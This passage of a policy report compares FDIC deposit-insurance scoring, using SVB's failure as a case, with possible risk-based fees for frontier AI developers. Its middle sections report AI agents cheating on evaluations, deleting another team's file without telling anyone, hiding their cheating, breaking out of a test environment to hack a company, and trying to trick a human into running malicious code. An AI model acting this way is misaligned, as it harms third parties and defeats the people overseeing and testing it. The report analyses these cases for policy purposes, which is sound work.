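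Recognizing the losses would have lowered SVB's capital ratio but hardly changed its score. The leverage ratio makes up only 5 percent of the performance score, and its contribution stops rising once leverage falls to 6 percent. If a bank with 8 percent leverage lost all its capital, this measure would add only 1.4 points to its performance score. Examiners would certainly step in long before that, but the scorecard alone would raise the bank's premium by about a quarter of a basis point.

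A partial fix, in which capital rules counted losses only on securities outside the held-to-maturity portfolio, could also backfire. Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, has pointed out that 85 percent of SVB's securities losses were in that portfolio. He suggested that the share might have been higher if such a rule had given SVB a reason to move more securities there.

The second omission was uninsured deposits, which made up 94 percent of the SVB group's deposits, against an average of 41 percent at other large banks. The scorecard's main funding measure is core deposits as a share of liabilities. Core deposits exclude brokered deposits and large time deposits (money left for a fixed term), but they can include a company's $50 million checking account, which the company can empty in an afternoon. Deposits of all kinds made up 89 percent of the SVB group's liabilities, and the 2010 proposal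 gave the safest score to any bank with at least 79 percent in core deposits, so SVB probably scored at or near the safest level on this measure. The Federal Reserve's supervisors used a similar ratio, which made SVB's funding look comparatively stable, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

More than half of SVB's deposits came from companies backed by venture capital, whose investors knew each other and gave similar advice. Customers withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and SVB expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days. The FDIC had based its assumptions about deposit withdrawals on large banks that failed or nearly failed from 2007 to 2009.

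SVB had also grown very fast. The group's assets rose by 271 percent from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, while the industry's rose by 29 percent. The large-bank scorecard counts growth only in loan portfolios, but SVB had put much of the new money into securities.

Neither the unrealized losses nor the uninsured deposits would have been fatal alone. A bank can wait out a fall in bond prices if its depositors stay, and large depositors have little reason to leave a bank with sound assets. According to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 10 percent of banks had larger unrealized losses than SVB, and 1 percent had a higher share of uninsured deposits. If the two were unrelated, only about one bank in a thousand would have exceeded SVB on both. The scorecard adds up its performance measures, so it doesn't charge extra when two weaknesses make each other worse. A measure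 that multiplied unrealized losses by the share of uninsured deposits would probably have singled SVB out.

### Correcting the score by hand

The FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Total Score Adjustments* shows how often staff have adjusted a large bank's total score, which they can move by up to 15 points. It covers the 58 quarters from spring 2011 to autumn 2025. No more than 11 adjustments were in force at once, and every increase before 2023 was for 5 points. For a bank with a score of 40 and an assessment base of $200 billion, a 5-point increase adds about $19 million a year to the premium, and a 15-point increase adds about $74 million.

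Staff increased the number of upward adjustments to banks' scores from three at the end of 2021 to eight a year later, while interest rates were rising. The first 15-point increase took effect in the quarter when SVB failed, and the first 10-point increase in the next quarter. The list doesn't include bank names, so we can't tell from it whether SVB had an adjustment.

FDIC staff used an earlier version of this power more often. From 2006 to 2008 they made between 2 and 16 adjustments a quarter, each limited to half a basis point. Adjustments are rarer today partly because each must change a bank's score by at least 5 points. In 2018 one bank complained that the scorecard overstated the risk of its interest-only mortgages. The FDIC recalculated the score to allow for this, found a difference of less than 5 points and did not adjust it.

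Banks can ask the FDIC to adjust their total scores, and the FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Requests for Adjustments to Total Score* summarizes 14 requests from 2018 to 2025. The FDIC granted half of them at least in part. In two of those cases, it agreed that the standard loss assumptions were too harsh for the bank's government-guaranteed loans.

In December 2019 a bank disputed a 5-point increase in its score over its collateralized loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans. The bank held securities rated AAA and AA, whose holders get paid first, and argued that other investors would absorb losses before it did. The FDIC kept the increase, replying that the score had understated the bank's concentration in higher-risk assets compared with other large banks, and that these securities counted as higher-risk. The bank's argument concerned only the chance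 that borrowers would default. SVB's government-backed mortgage securities also had very little default risk, but they lost value when interest rates rose.

In a 2025 case, a bank with loans to venture-backed start-ups asked the FDIC to remove a 10-point increase. The FDIC cut it to 5 points because the bank now managed those loans better, but kept the rest because of the bank's "large deposit concentration" and unresolved concerns about liquidity. Staff were manually charging for a risk that the formula still didn't measure, but they seem to have started only after SVB had shown how dangerous it was.

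### Better ratings under a new rule

A score can also improve because regulators change the rule. The Federal Reserve gives large banking groups three ratings, for capital, for liquidity, and for governance and controls. Each rating has four grades, and the lowest two are deficient-1 and the more severe deficient-2. Until 2025 a single deficient grade of either kind meant that a group was not "well managed", which could stop it from buying other banks. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve decided that a group with one deficient-1 grade could still count as well managed, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes revisions to rating system for large banks* (2025) reports.

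American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that about 80 percent of large groups counted as well managed in 2026, up from around 60 percent in 2025 and less than 40 percent in 2024. The new rule raised even the 2025 figure, which the Federal Reserve had originally put below half. Supervisors also closed or softened some findings to follow new instructions to focus on direct threats to a bank's safety. Some banks may have become better managed, but the percentages can't show how many.

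Under the 2025 rule, SVB's group would have counted as well managed seven months before it collapsed. In August 2022 supervisors rated it satisfactory for capital and liquidity and deficient-1 for governance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had reasonably complained that most large groups were failing under the old system while their capital and liquidity stayed above the required minimums, and she suspected that examiners' subjective views on governance were the reason. But SVB's group also had a good capital ratio and weak governance.

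FDIC premiums use CAMELS ratings, which the 2025 rule did not change. But a supervisor could similarly relax the grading behind any charge based on its grades, and the fund would then collect less money for the same risk.

### Does the G-SIB score measure harm to others?

The G-SIB score is harder to test than the FDIC's because it is supposed to measure the damage a failure would do. Regulators would need to see several very large banks fail without a rescue to know whether a bank with twice the score does twice the harm. SVB was not a G-SIB, but when it failed the government protected all its depositors to stop the panic from spreading. The G-SIB score, which is based mainly on size and connections to other financial firms, did little to predict that danger.

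Economists have also built measures of systemic risk from share prices. One of the best known, SRISK, estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × E × (1 − d)

Here D is the bank's debt, E is the market value of its shares, d is the fraction of that value it would probably lose in the crash, and k is the capital it needs as a fraction of its assets, often 8 percent. Suppose two banks each have $900 billion of debt and shares worth $100 billion. If the first would lose half its market value in a crash, its shortfall is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.5, or $26 billion. If the second would lose a fifth, the result is slightly negative, so it has no shortfall. The two banks could have the same G-SIB score, because the score doesn't measure how a bank would fare when the whole market falls.

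Market prices did not give a clear warning about SVB, although they change daily and a bank would find them harder to manipulate than its year-end derivatives figures. The group's share price fell in 2022 along with the technology sector, then stayed fairly stable until 8 March 2023. On 1 March, 12 of the 24 analysts covering the shares rated them a buy and only one rated them a sell. Moody's had not changed the group's credit rating since 2007. Some investors did see trouble, since bets against the shares began to rise in April 2022. Market measures therefore seem more useful as a check on a supervisor's score than as a replacement for it.

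### Charging banks for failing together

The FDIC's scorecards judge each bank separately, so a bank pays the same whether it would fail alone or in a crowd. Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer (2010), in *Systemic risk and deposit insurance premiums*, proposed that premiums should also rise when banks are likely to fail together. Joint failures cost an insurer more per bank, because it has to sell the assets of many failed banks at once and the prices fall. A simple formula for this is:

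fair premium = p × (L + q × X)

In this formula, p is the bank's chance of failing, L is the insurer's loss if the bank fails alone, q is the chance that many other banks fail at the same time if this one does, and X is the extra loss in that case. Suppose two banks each have a p of 1 percent, an L of $1 billion and an X of $500 million. The first has unusual local business and a q of 10 percent, so it should pay $10.5 million, while the second makes the same loans as other banks and has a q of 80 percent, so it should pay $14 million.

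An article on the policy site VoxEU makes a related case for a European deposit insurance scheme. It argues that a fair premium includes a large charge for losses that tend to come in recessions, and that few if any national schemes impose one. Without that charge, banks have a reason to choose investments that do badly in recessions, since these pay more and don't raise their premiums. If many banks choose the same investments, they are likely to fail together.

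The main difficulty is estimating q, because regulators see a wave of bank failures only once every few decades, and the next wave may come from a different kind of asset. The same charge might suit AI developers, who could share a flaw if they copied each other's training methods, but q would be even harder to estimate for them.

### Too few disasters to learn from

The FDIC had enough failures to fit its small-bank formula directly to them. *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis, counts 489 failures from 2008 to 2013, including 157 in 2010. Statisticians often want at least ten events for each weight they estimate, so a formula with eight measures needs about 80 failures. Where failures were scarce, the FDIC used examiners' downgrades or its analysts' rankings instead, and the formula fitted to downgrades did poorly in 2006.

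An insurer can't learn much from the absence of frontier AI catastrophes so far. If a developer has an annual chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that n developer-years pass without one is (1 − p)^n. Five developers over four years make 20 developer-years. Even if p were 14 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of no catastrophe in that time, so an insurer can't rule out values of p much below 14 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence. For a $500 billion disaster, the expected annual harm from one developer could then be anywhere from almost nothing to about $70 billion. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. That is 600 years for five developers, and the record would count only if their models stayed equally dangerous throughout.

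## What could be scored in an AI developer?

Without a record of catastrophes, an insurer of AI developers would have to score things it can observe now that probably correlate with risk. These fall under the three parts of expected loss, which are exposure, likelihood and severity. Training compute, revenue and user numbers indicate exposure, meaning how much of the world a developer's models affect. Test results, past incidents and the quality of safety practices help estimate likelihood. Severity depends on the worst a model could do and how many people and systems it could reach.

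| Measure | Stands for | Who holds the data | Can an outsider check it? | How a developer could improve its score without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Exposure | Developer, cloud provider | Partly, from cloud bills and chip purchases | Train just under a threshold |
| Revenue | Exposure | Developer | Yes, from audited accounts | Keep the strongest models for internal use |
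| Users | Exposure | Developer | Roughly | Sell through partners that hold the customer accounts |
| Safety-framework rating | Likelihood | Anyone, since companies publish the documents | The text, but not the practice | Write better promises |
| Behaviour in tests | Likelihood | Whoever runs the tests | Yes, with access to the model | Train on similar test items |
| Incidents | Likelihood | Developer, sometimes a victim | Only those that come to light | Look less hard for them |
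| Dangerous capabilities | Severity | Developer, testers with deep access | Yes, if testers can switch off the safeguards | Test with little effort |
| Perplexity | Severity | Developer | Only with the unfinished model | Change the test text |
| Reach | Severity | Developer | Partly | Leave connections to other systems out of the report |

### Compute, revenue and users

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which developers a rule covers. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and two engineers counting the operations in the same run should get about the same number. But outsiders seldom see that number, so a supervisor would need a legal right to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company keeps private because they are commercially sensitive.

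A fixed threshold is also easy to avoid. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations and would owe $50 million for any model above 10^26. If it cut the run by 6 percent, it would owe nothing, and the model would be almost as capable. Under a charge proportional to compute, the same cut would save it only about $3 million.

A developer can also keep its compute low while giving up little or no capability. It can improve its algorithms so that each operation achieves more, or train a small model on a large model's answers. If the rule counts only the main training run, the developer can move work to later stages. Trout's fee and Mehta's scores would both use effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. Mehta also prefers thresholds that move with the industry, because developers would find it harder to time releases around them.

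Revenue is the easiest figure to check because auditors already check it, but revenue and user numbers both leave out the internal models that Mehta's scheme covers. Developers often use their most capable systems in-house before release, when few rules apply. A person who asks for recipes also counts as one user, the same as a programmer running a thousand agents.

### Dangerous capabilities

Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring severity. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses models in five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. An insurer could set a higher rate for a model that exceeded a preset level in any of them.

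A developer that tests its own models can get a reassuring result by not trying hard, for instance by giving a model few attempts and no tools. Outside testers can check the result only if they get the same access as the developer's staff. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores on these tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. In the other passes, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. An insurer that used the raw pass rate would overestimate some models' hacking skill by as much as five times.

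### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more general yardstick for capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. The model reads a document one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its score depends on the probabilities, p, that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

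log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37 percent. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a probability of about 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a probability of about 50 percent.

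He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He published OpenAI's figures to start the process, although they give competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability. It comes from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026),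 a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A fee based on loss would be highest for GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

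Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (margin of error 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them, especially if a cap left later training as the only way to improve.

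Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can change the number without changing the model's abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that companies' figures aren't comparable because Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. A company that splits the file into 1,300 tokens would report an average loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,800 would report 0.65 and appear far closer to any limit.

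A supervisor could remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. It would also need to test every developer's model on the same secret text, since each company now tests on its own code. Kaplan therefore treats only the slopes of the curves as comparable. Without a shared text, a developer whose premium depended on its score could test on less predictable code to appear less capable.

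The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. A fee on loss would create a similar but weaker incentive.

The two companies are closer than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies, which OpenAI's proposal leaves out. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out one clear advantage of perplexity over compute. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and perplexity reflects those gains. Perplexity would be a reasonable input to a fee if a supervisor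 measured it and scored later training separately, but it doesn't measure how careful a developer is.

### Grading safety promises

Outside ratings of developers' safety frameworks are the closest thing AI has to examiners' management grades. A safety framework is the document explaining how a company will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

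All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already named. Seven had no commitment to internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent, so companies could score higher using practices that already exist.

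Like cyber insurers' questionnaires, this rating relies on what companies write rather than what they do, which is a serious flaw if it is used to set a fee. A developer could triple its score by editing a document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and add that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that their grades involve judgment.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine could discourage specific promises, since a company can't easily break a promise to "consider" something. A fee discount for specific promises would encourage developers to make them, but a supervisor would have to check that developers kept them.

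Frameworks also change quickly. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite replaced its earlier commitments to pause or halt with roadmaps and risk reports. A developer rated in 2025 could therefore still get a discount for a commitment it has since dropped.

### How often agents cheat

Tests of how AI models behave don't rely on developers' promises. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to publish AI models' results on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan runs each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team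 was using and didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

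These rates differ far more than the developers' revenue or compute would suggest, so they could support meaningfully different fees. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Cheating may also go along with worse behaviour. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

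Google's three models have different cheating rates, which is the main difficulty in turning these results into one number for a company. Suppose a developer has models with the same three rates, and they handle 60, 30 and 10 percent of its traffic, with the least honest model handling the least. Its average cheating rate is about 17 percent. If the developer could choose which model to submit, its rate would be 8 percent. An insurer should probably weight by use, because a developer that moved customers to its more honest models would then lower both its score and the danger.

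The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on who measures it and how. Kouremetis reports that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and that another audit found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Dreadnode found it in 37.1 percent of passes. The audits used different models and counted different things, but an insurer's choice of audit would still make the rate many times higher or lower.

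Instructions also affect the score. Dreadnode's strictest warning against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though it made four models cheat more. A developer could improve its score about fourfold by adding such a warning to every test, but customers would see the improvement only if they got the same warning.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations and counted attempts by five models in 475 runs each (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*, gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. The two organisations tested different generations of models on different tasks, so both may be right. But the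 insurer's choice of test could raise or lower a developer's fee relative to its rival's.

AISI's researchers found that models didn't always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case.

### Counting incidents

Several incidents in 2026 went beyond cheating on a test. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

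In August AISI reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions online during a hacking exercise. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an agent tried to trick a human into running malicious code. The targets included real people and organisations, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). A Spanish blog post, *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replied that the test conditions didn't match normal use.

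Incidents are better evidence than test scores in that they involve real systems, but they are hard to turn into a rate. Nineteen actions in 10 runs could count as 19 incidents, 10 or one. Both episodes also happened during security tests, so a developer whose models face more of these tests will have more incidents on its record.

Larger collections have the same weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes 18 cases from METR's own evaluations. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user complaints and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI model categorized them. A popular product will attract more complaints than an obscure one that fails just as often.

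A fee based on reported incidents could also punish honesty. Suppose two developers' agents each misbehave 1,000 times a year. One developer monitors its agents closely and reports 900 cases, while the other hardly looks and reports 100. The careful developer would pay nine times as much. An insurer could reduce this effect by charging much more for incidents that outsiders discover than for those the developer reports itself.

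In METR's catalogue, no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, and routine monitoring could have caught every case. If that remains true, an inspector could also estimate how often each developer's agents misbehave by reading a random sample of its logs, without relying on what the developer chooses to report.

### Mehta's three scores

Mehta offers the most complete attempt to combine such measures. He scores each internal model on Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), Cumulative Red-Team Hours and an Alignment Robustness Score. He uses the scores to decide which safeguards a developer must apply, not to set a fee. ECAR estimates how much damage a model could do if it turned against its users' intentions:

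ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the model's effective training compute, and A and R are its autonomy and reach, which Mehta scales from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's leaders. When a developer discloses too little for an assessor to be sure of A or R, the assessor gives each a range. Mehta uses the top of the range, so secrecy counts against the developer.

His example is a hypothetical Model X, a research agent that about 400 of a developer's staff use. Its compute is 3 × 10^26 operations. It has broad access to tools and can work on long tasks, but it can't deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to the system that builds the company's software. The best estimate of its ECAR is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10^25. The top of both ranges gives 6.4 × 10^25. Mehta's strictest tier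 begins at 5 × 10^25, so the uncertainty alone moves Model X into it. He stresses that all his thresholds are illustrative.

He blames the result on the developer's partial disclosure of which tools the model can use, which made the range for autonomy wide. Based on his own numbers, reach seems to have contributed more.

| Autonomy | Reach | ECAR | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (best estimate) | 0.15 (best estimate) | 3.15 × 10^25 | No |
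| 0.85 (top of range) | 0.15 (best estimate) | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 0.70 (best estimate) | 0.25 (top of range) | 5.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 0.85 (top of range) | 0.25 (top of range) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

Model X would stay in the strictest tier even if the developer revealed everything about the model's tools and the assessor confirmed the estimate of 0.70. It would leave only if the developer also showed which other systems the model could affect. The rule rewards disclosure, but a developer would need to know which disclosures count.

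Multiplying the factors also gives a completely isolated model an ECAR near zero, because it has almost no reach, even though its owner could connect it to other systems in a day. Mehta addresses this by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models and recalculating when a model's connections change. He sets no minimum for autonomy, so a chatbot that can only answer questions would score close to zero even if its answers could help someone make a biological weapon. ECAR therefore measures the danger of a model acting by itself better than the danger of people misusing it.

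The second measure is the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta multiplies each group's hours by a weight for its independence and another for its access to the model. The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for generous outside access, and 0.2 for ordinary outside use.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
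|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The floor for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls short by 412. The developer could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or with 412 hours from the institute if it gave the institute full access. This difference gives the developer a strong incentive to let outsiders in. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, which would make each of the team's hours count for more under Mehta's formula.

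Because independence matters so much, developers and evaluators would argue over the weights. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted personal gifts, and Transluce took no money from the companies. It is hard to say whether Transluce's weight should be 1.0, 0.7 or something lower. With full access, the difference between 1.0 and 0.7 on 1,000 hours of testing is 300 weighted hours, almost a third of the floor.

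Transluce follows a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish a policy on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks it can't stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope that a company will invite them back. A fee based on evaluations would make these conflicts more serious, because a friendly evaluator could then save the company money.

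Testing hours measure effort rather than results. A team that finds ten serious flaws adds no more to the total than a team of the same size that finds none, and the formula doesn't account for whether the developer fixed them. Mehta treats a low total as a sign of uncertainty and acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't always safer. He would also discount hours that repeat earlier tests, since a developer could otherwise reach a high total by repeating the same tests.

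The third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1. It reflects how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and limits its use of tools when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. Model X scores 0.62, below a floor of 0.75, because it refuses consistently in short tests but less reliably on long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for combining the parts. A developer could raise the score by training on the standard set of tests.

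Model X therefore fails on all three measures. It loses its connection to the software-building system until an independent audit, and it can write only to approved places outside its own network. The developer may not give it more users or tools, and must pay for more independent evaluation, which will also add to its weighted hours. A low score on either of the other two measures is enough to tighten the controls, so a developer can't make up for a high ECAR by skipping tests.

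Mehta thinks gaming is the most important way his scheme could fail, and his remedies copy the output floor for banks' internal models. Any trained assessor would use standard tables to set autonomy (A) and reach (R). The developer would publish its own ECAR beside the standard one, and outside auditors could penalise a material misstatement. The tables would prevent most of the gaming, since A and R are the easiest inputs to argue down. If a developer persuaded an assessor that Model X's reach was 0.10 at most, the model's score would fall to 2.55 × 10^25 with no change to the model itself.

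### Where the bank analogy fails

Mehta lists several places where his comparison with banking breaks down. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, so an auditor can check one side of the balance sheet against the other. No such equation exists for capability, so nobody can add up a developer's models to see whether something is missing. Banks also have lenders and trading partners who continually adjust the price of dealing with them, and a supervisor can watch those prices for signs of trouble. No market continually prices the risk that a developer's model will cause a disaster. AI also moves faster than credit, so a supervisor has less time to judge whether a score is right.

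Finally, AI has no lender of last resort. When banks' capital proves too small, a central bank can lend them money and stop a panic. Mehta sees no equivalent tool for a misaligned system that has begun to spread, so he ties his scores to safeguards that apply beforehand. An insurance fund could pay some of the victims afterwards, but it couldn't stop the system.

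## What would an AI fee schedule look like in numbers?

A regulator that accepted the available measures of AI risk, despite their flaws, would still have to convert them into fees. The example here uses three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, with invented round figures that keep the arithmetic easy.

| Developer | Frontier spending per year | Performance score | Severity factor | Share of reach |
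|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 40 | 1.2 | 60% |
| B | $20 billion | 70 | 1.0 | 30% |
| C | $10 billion | 60 | 0.8 | 10% |

Frontier spending is what a developer spends on building and running its most capable models. The performance score runs from 0 to 100, like the FDIC's for large banks, and a higher score means more risk. A regulator might base it on test results, incidents and inspections. The severity factor represents the worst harm a developer's models could do, and the share of reach is the developer's share of the world's frontier model use. Developer A has the most dangerous models but handles them carefully. B is careless, and C is nearly as careless but has weaker models.

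### The FDIC's method

As in the FDIC's scorecard, the regulator multiplies the performance score by the severity factor to get a total score. A total of 30 carries a rate of 5 basis points and a total of 90 carries 32, with a straight line between them:

rate = 5 + 27 × (total score − 30) ÷ 60

| Developer | Total score | Rate | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 13.1 bp | $52.4 million |
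| B | 70 | 23.0 bp | $46.0 million |
| C | 48 | 13.1 bp | $13.1 million |
| Total | | | $111.5 million |

B spends half as much as A but owes nearly as much. A and C pay the same rate for opposite reasons, and it is unclear whether they should. A's severity factor is 1.5 times C's, and the FDIC's limits would not allow a larger ratio even if A's worst model could do a hundred times as much harm as C's.

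Using a straight line to convert scores into fees is also a choice. On the FDIC's curve, which rises slowly at first and then steeply, the same scores give fees of $31.6 million for A, $33.2 million for B and $7.9 million for C, so B pays the most. The FDIC curved its line to fit estimates of how often banks fail. Nobody has such estimates for AI developers, so a regulator would have little basis for preferring either shape.

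### A fund or an incentive?

Suppose one of the three developers causes a disaster that costs outsiders $125 billion. At $111.5 million a year, the three would need 1,121 years to save that much, or about 120 years with 3 percent interest and no payouts in the meantime. Borrowing the money and repaying it from later fees wouldn't work at this level, because 4 percent interest on $125 billion is $5 billion a year, 45 times what the fees bring in. To fill the fund in ten years, the developers would have to pay $12.5 billion a year, or 18 percent of their frontier spending.

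Fees of $111.5 million a year cover expected losses only if a disaster of this size happens about once in 1,121 years across all three developers. The range of 5 to 32 basis points comes from banking, and nothing known about AI supports that frequency. If the chance were 1 percent a year, the fees would need to total $1.25 billion a year, about eleven times as much.

A fee that doesn't fill a fund can still be useful if it changes what developers do. Its effect on them depends on how much they save by becoming safer. The table shows the saving from a ten-point improvement in each performance score. The last column assumes that the improvement costs each developer 0.25% of its frontier spending, and shows how many times higher all rates would have to be for the fee saving alone to cover that cost.

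| Developer | Saving from ten points | Assumed cost | Rates would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $21.6 million | $100 million | 4.6 times as high |
| B | $9.0 million | $50 million | 5.6 times as high |
| C | $3.6 million | $25 million | 6.9 times as high |

Nobody has yet charged a developer such a fee, so nobody has measured how one would respond. But A's frontier spending reaches $52.4 million, its whole annual fee, in less than 12 hours, so the fee seems unlikely to delay a release. A House discussion draft would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, so one violation that lasted 53 days could cost A more than a year's fee.

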